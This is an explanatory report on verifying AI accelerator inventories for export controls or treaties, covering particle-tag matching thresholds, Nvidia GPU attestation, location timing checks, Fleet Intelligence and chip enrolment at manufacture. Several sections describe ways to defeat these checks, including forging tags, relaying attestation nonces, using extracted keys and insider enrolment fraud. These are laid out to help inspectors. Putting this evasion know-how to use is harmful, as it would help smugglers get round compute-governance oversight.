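Even to verify a cap, inspectors would have to do more than count machines. A company could hide extra processors inside the chassis being counted, so inspectors would have to open some of the chassis. Processors are also much smaller than warheads. An employee could carry one out in a bag during the freeze, so monitoring the gates would mean searching people as well as vehicles.

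Tags at the prototype's price would cost about $17,000 per server, roughly 5 percent of the $333,000 upper limit for an H200 baseboard. DeLand and colleagues cite Fetter and Garwin's earlier suggestion that a tagging system might reasonably cost a few percent of the cost of the items it covers. Servers could be cheaper to cover than warheads, because a company that never moves its tags separately could put a hundred in one sealed case with a single motion sensor.

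## Reading a tag and setting the match threshold

A returning inspector has to decide whether a tag's pattern is the enrolled one, both for tags stuck to a server and for tags kept in a box beside it. Two readings of the same tag never agree exactly, because the reader sits slightly differently each time and the focus and lighting vary. The software therefore gives each comparison a score and passes the tag if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The threshold determines how many genuine tags fail and how accurate a forgery has to be to pass.

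### From a picture to a score

Hill and colleagues give the full calculation for the reflective particle tag as BDM read it in the early 1990s. Once the operator has aligned the reader, it takes a picture under each of its 20 lamps. Each picture has 484 by 512 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. The software keeps only the brightest 1 percent, about 2,500 pixels, so that it compares the light from the crystals and ignores the background.

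It then compares each picture with the reference picture taken under the same lamp. It shifts and turns the new picture until the white squares on the mark are in their expected positions, which lines up the two pictures to within about one pixel. It discards everything outside the area that both pictures cover. Then it moves the new picture one more pixel in each of eight directions, turns it slightly each way, and keeps the highest score.

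If *a* and *b* are the brightnesses of the same pixel in the two pictures, the score is:

100 × Σ*ab* ÷ √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

The sums run over all the pixels in the shared area. Suppose a reference picture has three pixels, of brightness 200, 0 and 150. If the lamp is half as bright at the next reading, the pixels measure 100, 0 and 75 and the score is still 100, so a dimmer lamp does not lower the score. If a different tag gives 0, 200 and 150, the score is 36.

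The software takes the median, or middle value, of the 20 scores, one from each lamp. This protects the owner of a genuine tag, because a few bad pictures can't make the tag fail. It also helps a forger, who needs good scores under only 11 lamps and can fail completely under the other nine.

By 2009, Sandia was using methods that computer-vision researchers had developed for recognising one object in different photographs. In *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, Gonzales, Wang and colleagues describe software that looks for patches of connected pixels that stay about the same size as the brightness cut-off changes. One picture of a tag contained 12,215 of these patches. The software uses 128 numbers to describe how the brightness changes across each patch, and these numbers don't depend on the patch's size or rotation or on the strength of the light. It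 pairs patches from two pictures if their descriptions are close and the best candidate is at least 20 percent better than the second best.

Some of these pairs will be accidental, so the software checks which ones fit a single movement of the picture. It picks three pairs at random and works out the shift, turn and stretch that would carry the three patches in one picture onto their partners in the other. Then it counts how many other pairs the same movement brings to within one pixel of each other. It repeats this many times and keeps the movement that fits the most pairs. The score, which Gonzales and colleagues call the match percentage, is the number of pairs that fit divided by the number of patches in the new picture.

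Any three pairs fit some movement, so even unrelated pictures score slightly above zero. In a picture with 12,215 patches, three pairs give a score of about 0.02 percent.

### Two kinds of error

A false rejection occurs when the software fails the right tag, and a false acceptance when it passes a wrong one. Raising the threshold makes false rejections more common and false acceptances rarer. BDM calculated both rates for two thresholds, using readings from September and October 1991:

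| Threshold for the median score | Genuine tags rejected | Wrong tags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 41.2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 5 in 10<sup>49</sup> |

BDM chose 20.6 to keep both rates below one in a million. No experiment could measure a rate of 3 in 10<sup>22</sup>, so BDM presumably estimated it by fitting probability curves to its data, as it had done to predict the error rate in the 1990 trial. An inspector is far more likely to open the wrong reference file than to find two tags that resemble each other by chance.

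The threshold also depends on the equipment. In the 1990 trial, scores were generally higher when the same set of equipment took both the reference and check readings. BDM confirmed the effect with 20 controlled readings and warned that it could make the false rejection rate fluctuate. Differences between operators mattered much less. Inspectors who enrol tags with one reader and check them with another should therefore set the threshold from readings taken the same way.

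### Sandia's test of 244 tags

Gonzales and colleagues had 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, each taken under one of four lamps. They compared one randomly chosen picture of each tag with all 4,932 pictures, for a total of 1,203,408 comparisons. A comparison should pass only if both pictures show the same tag under the same lamp.

| Type of comparison | Number | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
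| Same tag, same lamp | 1,005 | 45.47% | 3.28% | 55.42% |
| Different tag or different lamp | 1,192,297 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.46% |

Any threshold between 0.46 and 3.28 percent would have separated the two groups perfectly. That gap is narrow compared with the difference between the averages. Gonzales and colleagues traced the low scores among the true matches to poorly focused pictures, which give the software fewer patches to pair.

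Poor focus might also explain the highest false score, although the paper doesn't suggest it. Three pairs always fit, so a picture with only about 650 patches would score 0.46 percent against any other. If poor focus is the cause, a designer could raise the lowest true score and lower the highest false score by refusing to score blurred pictures.

The results cover 1,193,302 comparisons, 10,106 fewer than the team attempted, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. The total equals 242 × 4,931, the number left if the team dropped two of the 244 chosen pictures and left out each remaining picture's comparison with itself. Leaving out the self-comparisons would be sensible, since a picture always matches itself. But if the team dropped two pictures because the software couldn't process them, an inspector would have counted them as failed readings.

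The team then added a second check, in which the software rejected any match that needed a shift of 100 pixels or more, a rotation of 2 degrees or more, or a scale change of 2 percent or more. The operator lines up the camera with marks on the tag, so two pictures of the same tag should need only a small adjustment to align. All 1,005 true matches passed this check and none of the false ones did, whatever their scores. Gonzales and colleagues still wouldn't rely on it alone, because the software could occasionally match two unrelated tags with a small adjustment by chance.

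Later Sandia readers used the camera to handle focus. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues planned to photograph each tag at seven depths, 80 micrometres apart, so that every part of a slightly tilted tag would be sharp in at least one image.

### What zero errors can prove

With the threshold in the gap, the 2009 software made no false acceptances in 1,192,297 comparisons, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians take 3 ÷ *n* as the 95 percent upper bound. For 1,192,297 independent comparisons, the bound would be about 1 in 400,000.

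But the comparisons were not independent. The collection held about 20 pictures of each tag, and comparing tag 12 with five pictures of tag 80 adds little to comparing it with one. The 244 tags form only 244 × 243 ÷ 2 = 29,646 different pairs, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Even this is too optimistic, since each tag appears in 243 pairs and one unusual tag could cause errors in many of them. At the other extreme, the 244 tags make only 122 pairs with no tag in common, and 122 comparisons without an error give a bound of 2.4 percent. That is surely too pessimistic, but the test can't establish a rate close to one in a million.

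BDM's Universal Reader replaced the earlier reader and could also read BDM's loop seals and tamper tape with hematite. Its target error rate was one in a million, and Hill and colleagues state that its thresholds keep both false matches and false rejections below that rate. Demonstrating this by counting errors would take about 3 million comparisons between different tags and 3 million readings of genuine ones. Even if every pair of tags counted as independent, the comparisons would require about 2,450 tags.

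BDM's fitted curves could support such a claim with less data, but only if they have the right shape at the extremes, where there are few readings or none. The 2009 results show how wrong a curve can be there. Scores for true matches averaged 45.47 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so the lowest score was more than six standard deviations below the average. If the scores had followed a bell curve, one that low would turn up less than once in a billion comparisons. It turned up in a set of 1,005 because the low scores came from pictures with a specific fault, not from the ordinary variation a bell curve would describe.

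The test provides even less evidence about false rejection. With the threshold just below the lowest true score, none of the 1,005 true matches failed, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the false rejection rate. If the repeated pictures of each tag add no information, the bound is about 1.2 percent. The team also identified the gap after seeing the scores, whereas a fair test would use new tags and new pictures.

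### Fifteen hundred readings of three tags

In 2010 Merkle and colleagues tested a laptop-based prototype in 1,543 trials, removing the camera and repositioning it by hand before each reading. The system completed 86 percent of the trials, or about 1,327, and verified the tag in all of those. Misalignment caused no failures, so operators can evidently reposition a camera accurately enough using lines on a screen.

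The other 14 percent failed before the software could reach a decision. In 73 percent of these failures, the software couldn't read the printed label that identified which record to fetch. Failures to capture an image made up 25 percent, and data-handling errors made up 2 percent. Merkle and colleagues suggested replacing the printed label with a barcode.

All the trials used the same three tags. Reading a tag 500 times shows how much its score varies with the operator's hand, but not how much tags differ from one another. The next tag might have unevenly mixed resin or corrosion around its edges, or an inspector might have applied it to a curved surface. The trials also provide almost no evidence about false acceptance, because three tags make only three pairs and the reported results include no attempt to pass off one tag as another.

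The incomplete trials also matter, because an inspector using this prototype on 10,000 tags would have had to repeat about 1,400 readings. Some repeats would succeed, but the software may well fail again on a label it couldn't read the first time.

### Forged tags and altered patches

BDM's definition of false acceptance includes counterfeits, but its calculated rates, like Sandia's, cover only genuine tags that happen to resemble each other. These rates don't show how often a skilled counterfeiter would succeed.

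Data on random tags cannot fill this gap, because a forgery's score depends on the forger's tools and patience. Smartt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formalism for calculating an absolute value for a system's security, since security depends partly on how hard the tag is to replicate. The useful experiment would be to make increasingly accurate forgeries and record their scores.

The threshold still affects how accurate a forgery has to be. In the picture with 12,215 patches, a forger would need to match only 57 patches in the right places at a threshold just above 0.46 percent, about 400 at 3.28 percent, and about 3,700 at 30 percent. The curve that Gonzales and colleagues plotted suggests that even at 30 percent the software would have passed at least 97 percent of the true matches. A designer who expects forgers should therefore set the threshold as high as the acceptable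 rate of false rejections allows, rather than at the lowest value that excludes random tags.

The software should also require a pass under every lamp, as Gonzales and colleagues intended, instead of taking a median. This causes some false rejections. If a genuine tag fails under each lamp 0.1 percent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, it will fail under at least one of four lamps about 0.4 percent of the time.

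A high threshold won't expose a small alteration. If an attacker replaces a patch covering 2 percent of a tag, the software loses about 2 percent of its matching pairs, and a score of 45.5 percent falls to about 44.6. Genuine readings vary by much more than that. This matters most when the tag also serves as a seal, because a thin cut through the resin may be the only evidence that someone opened the item.

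Gonzales and colleagues recognised this weakness and planned a further test, which they had not yet built. Once the software has calculated the movement between the two pictures, it can line them up exactly and subtract one from the other. Random noise should leave small differences scattered across the tag, while a cut or a replaced patch should leave a cluster in one place.

BDM relied on a person's eyes for the same purpose, using a "blink" program that switched the screen between the reference picture and the new one more than once a second, so that anything that had moved or changed brightness seemed to flash. Astronomers used the same method to find moving objects among the stars, including Pluto in 1930. BDM found the program useful for training inspectors and confirming their findings. But it took about two minutes to start, and when BDM examined its own loop seals, inspectors found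 the tampering just as quickly by looking at the seals directly.

### False alarms among 10,000 tags

If a company had 10,000 tagged servers, even a low false rejection rate would produce a steady supply of failures.

| False rejection rate | Basis for the rate | Genuine tags failing in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Universal Reader's target | 0.01, or one in every 100 rounds |
| 1 in 1,000 | BDM's higher threshold, 41.2 | 10 |
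| 0.3% | Upper bound from the 2009 test, counting all 1,005 true matches | 30 |
| 1.2% | Upper bound from the same test, counting each tag once | 120 |
| 3% | At most, for the 2009 software with a threshold of 30% | 300 |

Suppose the company has swapped five of the servers and all five fail. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, five of the 15 failures are swaps, and an inspector can examine every failure closely. At 3 percent, the five swaps are among about 305 failures, and the inspector may start to explain failures away, as with the ultrasonic scanner.

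The simplest remedy is to read a failed tag again. If poor focus caused the failure, a second reading will usually pass. At a 3 percent failure rate, two unrelated failures in a row would occur nine times in 10,000. Corrosion or a scratch will cause the same failure again, so damaged tags need a separate procedure. Repeat readings also help a forger. A forged tag that passes half the time will pass at least one of two readings 75 percent of the time, so the inspector should limit the number of attempts in advance and record every score, including the failures.

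## Device identity keys and attestation in AI accelerators

A device identity key needs no match threshold, because a single wrong bit makes the whole response invalid. Software that compares two images of a particle tag must tolerate small differences, which a forger can exploit. Checking a key also doesn't require docking a reader or cleaning thermal paste off the package, and an inspector could check 10,000 servers over a network in an afternoon. But the inspector would see only the responses sent over the network, not the items themselves.

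### Signatures, certificates and challenges

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't use that key to sign.

An example with small numbers shows how signing works in RSA, a common signature method. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 5, the owner raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. To check the signature, someone else raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the original message. If an attacker changes the message to 6, the signature no longer matches. Anyone could find a private key of 7 by trial and error, so real keys have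 dozens or hundreds of digits.

A signature doesn't show who holds the private key, so the inspector also needs a certificate, which links a public key to a named device or organisation and is signed by an authority. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up a chain to a root certificate. The inspector has to get the root from a trustworthy source beforehand, since anyone who could plant a false root could make false certificates look genuine. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* gives a root's fingerprint, a short hash that an inspector can use to check a copy of the root.

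To rule out a recorded response, the inspector sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the device includes in what it signs. If the nonce is 256 bits long, an attacker has practically no chance of having recorded a response that contains it.

### One attestation of an Nvidia processor

Nvidia developed attestation for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the machines. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) traces the GPU version to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Before sending any data, the customer wants evidence that a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware will receive it. The customer doesn't need to know which GPU it is or which building it is in, but an inspector looking for a swapped server does.

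For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, Nvidia says that it fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host server. The certificate chain runs from this key up to Nvidia's root.

The request for an attestation goes through the host. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes the steps for a Hopper GPU. The verifier generates a nonce and passes it to Nvidia's management library, which passes it to the driver, the software through which the host operates the GPU. The driver requests signed measurements from a small processor inside the GPU. These values represent the firmware and settings in use, so altered firmware should produce different ones. The GPU signs them together with the nonce, and the host returns the signed report with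 the certificates.

The verifier then checks the report. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its software returns, of which these matter most for identity:

| Check | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to Nvidia's root and none has expired | Nvidia never certified this key, or its certificate is out of date |
| The nonce in the report is the one the verifier sent | The answer is a recording |
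| The signature fits the report | Someone altered the report, or a different key signed it |
| The firmware fingerprint in the certificate matches the one in the report | The signing key belongs to different firmware |
| The measurements match Nvidia's reference values | Someone changed the firmware or driver, or they are versions the verifier doesn't know |
| Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates | Nvidia no longer vouches for the key |

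Judging by the firmware fingerprint, the fused key probably certifies a second key that is specific to one firmware version, and the second key signs the reports.

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls the reference values "golden" measurements and describes a service that supplies them in signed files. One example of a file name, from the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, is NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. This file covers version 535.104.05 of the driver for the GH100, the chip in the H100 and H200. The verifier finds the files for the reported versions of the driver and firmware, checks Nvidia's signature on each, and compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values one by one. A genuine GPU running modified firmware would fail this comparison.

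Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires. The verifier asks an Nvidia server about each certificate and gets back "good", "revoked" or "unknown". An attacker could replay a "good" answer from before the revocation, so the verifier sends a second nonce and checks that the response includes it. The example command for this query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* omits the nonce and turns off verification of the response. That may be adequate for trying out the service, but not for inspections.

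The inspector can run these checks on a local computer or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Either way, a pass means only that some genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the evidence, so it would not reveal that the company had replaced one H200 with another. To detect a swap, the inspector has to compare the report's identifier for the individual GPU with the registry.

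### Who vouches for the key

An inspector who uses this system relies on Nvidia for the certificates, the reference values and the revocation list, and for the verdict too if Nvidia's remote service does the checking. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily remove this reliance. Intel's attestation service forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's verdict in its result. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error, and if Nvidia's is slow, the nonce may expire before the answer arrives.

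Depending on Nvidia for attestation may be acceptable for export controls, where the company and the inspectors answer to the same government. It would be harder to accept in a treaty, because one party would be relying on a company under the other's jurisdiction. Inspectors could reduce this dependence by keeping their own copies of the certificates and checking signatures themselves, but they would still need Nvidia to tell them which keys it has revoked.

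Other designs put the key in a separate chip. Google developed a security chip called Titan, which it mounts on its own server boards and certifies through its own authority. Such a chip identifies the board it sits on, so an accelerator moved to another board would lose its link to that identity. Google has run most of its AI accelerators in its own data centres, where outside inspectors have had little reason to check them.

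AMD's best-documented scheme covers its EPYC server processors rather than its Instinct AI accelerators. Each processor derives its attestation key from a secret inside the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so a firmware update produces a new key with a new certificate from AMD. A verifier can therefore refuse keys from versions with a known flaw. But the registry needs an identifier that stays the same across updates, or every updated processor will appear to be a new one.

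Caliptra is an open-source circuit design, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that manufacturers can build into their own chips. It derives one identity from a secret that the manufacturer puts into each chip, and a second that also depends on a value the owner can replace. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, has a standard for device certificates that allows for such replacements. The standard uses the term "certificate deactivation" for changing the input to a key's derivation, which changes the key pair and leaves the old certificate without a matching key.

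The same standard defines the issuer of device certificates as the owner of the root key, and doesn't require that owner to be the chip's maker. An inspectorate could in principle issue its own certificate for each chip it enrolled, and would then need the maker only for the reference values. Outsiders can also check Caliptra's source code for mistakes, but they can't see whether the manufacturer built the published design into the finished silicon, so they still have to trust the factory.

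### What a valid answer proves

When every check passes and the identifier matches the registry, the inspector knows that someone able to use the enrolled key signed the challenge after the inspector sent it. If the key has never left its chip, that chip was switched on at the time and could receive the inspector's messages. The measurements also show that it was running approved firmware.

The answer doesn't prove that it came from the box in front of the inspector. The company in the worked case could still relay the nonce from a dummy in the rack to the original server in another building, and that server's GPU would sign an accurate report. The messages are short, so even a slow connection could carry them.

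The relay is less of a problem for the cloud customers for whom Nvidia designed the system. A customer sets up encryption keys with the GPU that answered, so a machine in the middle can pass the encrypted data along but can't read it, wherever the GPU is. An inspector wants to locate the hardware, which the system was not designed to do.

### Defences against a relay

The most direct defence is for the inspector to control the connection. Querying a server over the company's network leaves the company's switches, cables and software between the inspector and the GPU. An inspector could instead unplug the network cables, plug in a trusted computer and send the challenge directly. An Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered "out-of-band" attestation, which generally means bypassing the host's operating system by using a separate management channel. However, the company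 also controls that channel unless the inspector plugs their own cable into it.

Isolating the server complicates the revocation check, because the verifier has to contact Nvidia. The inspector could bring a separate connection or save the evidence and submit it later. An inspector who saved it would learn that a key had been revoked only after leaving the site, a delay that also affects checks of the IAEA's metal seal.

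Even an isolated chassis could contain a hidden radio that relays messages to a genuine GPU elsewhere, so the inspector might make any relay carry more than a few short messages. After the attestation, a trusted computer could use the encrypted session to send the GPU several gigabytes of data a second and ask for results that depend on all of it. A dummy would have to forward all the data to the genuine GPU and return the results. A hidden mobile connection couldn't keep up, but a fibre through the floor could, so the inspector would still have to look for cables.

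An inspector could also try to detect a relay by timing the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each metre of distance adds about 10 nanoseconds to the round trip. If the genuine server is 300 metres away, the relay adds only 3 microseconds. The signature takes far longer to compute, and the request passes through several layers of software whose speed varies. If the total time varies by one millisecond between readings, the variation is more than 300 times the delay the inspector is trying to detect.

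Distance bounding avoids this problem by separating the fast step from the slow one. The chip first commits to a secret random value. The inspector then sends a short random value, and the chip immediately returns a simple combination of the two. The chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards, so the inspector doesn't have to time the signature. This method needs a circuit that can reply within nanoseconds. None of the checks in *GPU Claims* measures response time, so a data-centre GPU would probably need new hardware for distance bounding.

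Tying a GPU's identity to its surroundings also helps detect swapped parts. In Nvidia's large systems, the trays that hold the switches between GPUs have their own identities. Nvidia installs a key in each tray's security chip before shipping, and a certificate authority at the manufacturing site certifies the tray under Nvidia's root. The GPU's attestation results can optionally include its physical connections to the switches. If the registry recorded which GPUs belonged with which tray, an inspector could notice that a GPU had moved to another rack.

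The talk at the Confidential Computing Summit also covered attesting all the GPUs, main processors and switches in a rack as one system. An attacker would then have to relay answers for the whole rack. That requires more equipment, but a company that relays answers has to keep the original hardware running anyway. Linked identities therefore work well against removing a few GPUs from a genuine rack, but much less well against hiding the whole rack.

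### When a key leaks

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported extracting attestation keys from server processors, which let them sign false statements that verifiers accepted as genuine. The usual response is to revoke a leaked key, but this works only if someone knows about the leak. A smuggler who extracted a key would keep it secret, and checking a signature could not show whether it was made with the original key or a copy.

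Two machines with one key might still be detected if they answer from different places at the same time. Nvidia is in a good position to notice this, because the *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service says it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. But as with the cloned login key, a party that holds both the original and the copy can keep one of them from answering.

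Revoking one key is simple, but a weakness in a whole GPU model is harder to handle because no one can be sure which keys have leaked. If the authority revokes every key for the model, all 80,000 GPUs at a company with 10,000 eight-GPU servers would fail attestation, even if the company is honest. If the authority revokes nothing, a valid answer from that model no longer proves much. Nvidia's system also allows a temporary hold that produces a warning, which an authority could use to signal that a GPU's answer counts only together with a physical check.

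A firmware update can provide new keys, as on AMD's processors. This helps if the attacker extracted only the key for the old firmware. An attacker who has the chip's underlying secret can derive the new keys too, and nobody can replace a secret fused into silicon. A GPU whose underlying secret has been extracted needs another identity, such as a resin patch across its package and board, and someone has to enrol the patch without relying on the key. Applying the patch at the start, while the inspector can still trust the key, would be much cheaper.

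Verifiers are meant to reject a GPU's identity key once it is revoked, but the GPU still works for whoever has it. Wccftech reports that Nvidia has confirmed its tracking software has no kill switch either.

### Timing an answer to find a country

A timing check may show which country a chip is in even if it is too imprecise to show which room. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which relies on trusted "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the landmark measures the delay. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that it uses modern GPUs' existing ability to attest to their identity.

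A signal in fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between the landmark and the chip. If a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a landmark in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Cable detours and router delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. An honest owner may therefore fail the check because of a slow network, but added delay can't help a distant chip pass.

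That reasoning assumes the landmark can separate travel time from the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes between 40 and 60 milliseconds, and the landmark subtracts 60 when the chip took 40, it removes 20 milliseconds too many, which is the whole journey to Hainan and back. The designer has to measure how much signing times vary, or separate the fast reply from the slow signature, as in distance bounding.

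The landmark locates the key. In an Nvidia GPU the key is part of the processor, so while the key stays secret, the method also locates the processor. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler couldn't leave one genuine GPU in Malaysia to respond in place of a thousand others, as Company-1 could have done with buddy tags. The method would be much weaker if the key were on the board, because the smuggler could leave the board behind and ship the processors.

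Timing checks don't resolve Scher and Thiergart's concern about extracted keys. An attacker could put a copy of the key on an ordinary computer in Malaysia and send the GPU to China, and a more accurate clock wouldn't reveal the move. A check that places a device within a 400-kilometre circle also can't detect a dummy relaying responses from a GPU across the street, so it can't replace inspecting a particular rack.

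### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own software for this, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a tool for managing data centres. According to Nvidia, an operator installs an open-source program on each server. The program reports temperatures, power use and faults to a cloud service, and it can't change the server's settings. It also collects attestation evidence from the GPUs daily or on demand, and Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service returns a pass or fail for each. The software monitors the Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, but it attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The 91 H200 baseboards in New Jersey were Hopper products, so the software could have listed them but not confirmed their identity.

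Accounts differ on how Nvidia's GPU fleet software finds a GPU's location. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that it estimates the country from communication delays. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that it uses network telemetry and system configuration. Nvidia's own description includes no timed check, and mentions only one thing about location, that users can view their servers in groups enrolled at the same location.

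A smuggler can enter a false address in a configuration file and route traffic from Shanghai through a computer in Malaysia so that it arrives from a Malaysian IP address. The GPU is genuine, so it would still pass attestation, and only the network delay would be hard to disguise.

The software was optional for operators at first. In early November 2026, according to Infobae, Nvidia made it compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to be official partners, a status that brings public endorsement and preferential access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds". Reuters' *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify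 the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The announcement left out most of what an inspector would want to know. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say how location would be verified during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

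It is also unclear who receives the results. Infobae reports that the tool doesn't by default require customers to share location with Nvidia or the US government, and that an Nvidia spokesperson had earlier said regulators wanting data would contact the users directly. A company under suspicion would then supply the evidence about itself. An auditor could improve on this by sending a fresh nonce and checking the signed answers independently, instead of accepting a report the company downloaded from its dashboard.

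If such a rule had applied to Company-1, its alleged dummies would have been useless for this check, because a machine that doesn't work can't sign anything. The company would have had to either keep the servers in China connected to the software, where a timed check could have exposed them, or leave the software off those servers and hope that nobody asked why they weren't responding. A missing response is evidence only if the auditor has a list of the GPUs that should respond, which depends on how the manufacturer records each key when it makes the chip.

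A GPU that passes a location check may still be used by someone in another country. For example, a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing any chips. TecnoAndroid reports that the US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, address this separately, and Nvidia has said it will apply them worldwide.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned Fleet Intelligence in his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that he acknowledged at the hearing that computers with restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

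Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery. Huang has said that Nvidia studied all the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that is under investigation and denies wrongdoing, and "counted each one" of the units. Company-1's alleged replicas were built to pass such a count. Nvidia's staff would be much harder to fool if they sent each GPU a challenge over their own cable and compared the identifiers with Nvidia's sales records.

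## Enrolling chips at manufacture and keeping the registry accurate

A registry can omit a real GPU, or it can list a key that belongs to no GPU and could be used on a laptop to answer authentication challenges. Both errors start in the factory, long before an inspector sees the server.

### From wafer to server

Companies that design AI accelerators usually pay others to make them. A foundry prints the chips, a packaging firm often assembles and tests them, and other firms build the boards and servers. According to *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy hardware from the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots, packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery may give as many as ten parties access to a chip. There are detailed public accounts of enrolment for two open-source designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan (a design for security chips). The maker of an AI accelerator would have to solve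 the same enrolment problems.

An accelerator starts as one of about 60 identical rectangles, called dies, on a wafer of silicon. The foundry holds the masks, or stencils, for the design, so a dishonest manager could run extra wafers and sell dies that the designer never ordered. The extra dies would look identical to the ordered ones, and none of them would have an identity yet.

A chip gets its identity at wafer test, when a machine probes each die, checks that it works and burns an identifier into one-time fuses. In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the identifier has 256 bits, including 64 that number the individual die. The maker can use those 64 bits to encode the wafer lot and the die's position on the wafer. The identifier isn't secret, but the chip later uses it as an input when calculating its key. An insider at this stage could give two dies the same identifier, or record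 a working die as a failure and sell it.

The test machine can also lock each die before it ships to the packaging firm, so that only someone with the right token, a kind of password, can unlock it. In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the machine writes these tokens to the dies unencrypted. Anyone who copied them could unlock a stolen die, so each die should have its own token.

The packaging firm cuts up the wafer, mounts the accelerator die beside its memory, and tests the result. OpenTitan creates the identity key at this stage. On the factory floor, OpenTitan trusts only the chip itself and a local server with a hardware security module to handle secrets. The chip sends this server an authentication code that only genuine chips and the server should be able to compute. The server signs a certificate for the chip's public key and sends it to the registry.

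CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a similar sequence. The chip burns fuses to move through a series of states, so it can never return to an earlier one. The tester writes the chip's secret in the manufacturing state. The security module checks an authentication code on the chip's request before signing a certificate. The chip then enters a production state with very limited debugging access.

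An insider at this station could commit several kinds of fraud.

| Fraud | How an insider might do it | What the buyer gets | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key with no chip behind it | Have the server certify a request from software that imitates a chip | A computer that can answer for an accelerator that isn't there | Connecting directly to the chip |
| One chip enrolled twice | Repeat the enrolment with a new secret before the fuses lock | One accelerator that fills two places in an inventory | Making both identities do heavy work at the same time |
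| A chip left out | Divert it before it gets a certificate, or record it as a failure | An accelerator that nobody will look for | Accounting for every die |
| A copied key | Record the secret while the equipment is writing it | A copy that answers after the original has gone abroad | Answers from two places at once, if the holder is careless |

OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the packaging firm do not collude to attack the authentication step. The likely reason is that the foundry could work out from the masks how a genuine chip computes its code, and the packaging firm could use that knowledge to enrol imitations. Dividing the work between two companies gives no protection if they cooperate or if one group owns both.

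Board makers and server builders get the chip after it has a key, so they would find it harder to invent an identity. They could still misreport which accelerators went into which server, so the server builder should collect a signed response from every accelerator in the finished machine and send the full set to the registry with the buyer's name. In the Supermicro-linked case, the auditors could then have challenged the listed GPUs instead of counting servers.

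### Keys made inside the chip and outside it

A factory can generate a secret on its own equipment and inject it into the chip, or let the chip generate one from electrical noise and export only the public key. OpenTitan supports both methods.

Injecting secrets into chips is convenient, and a security module produces good random numbers. But whoever generates a secret can keep a copy, so Flashbots rejects the method altogether. One theft from the factory's server could also expose the keys of a whole production run. If each chip generated its own key, an attacker would have to extract the keys one chip at a time.

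A chip that makes its own key depends on its random number generator. If a fault left the generator with only a million possible outputs, there would be an even chance that two chips had the same key after about 1,200 had been made. The registry should therefore refuse any public key it already holds. This check wouldn't detect a generator deliberately weakened so that its outputs looked random but its designer could predict them.

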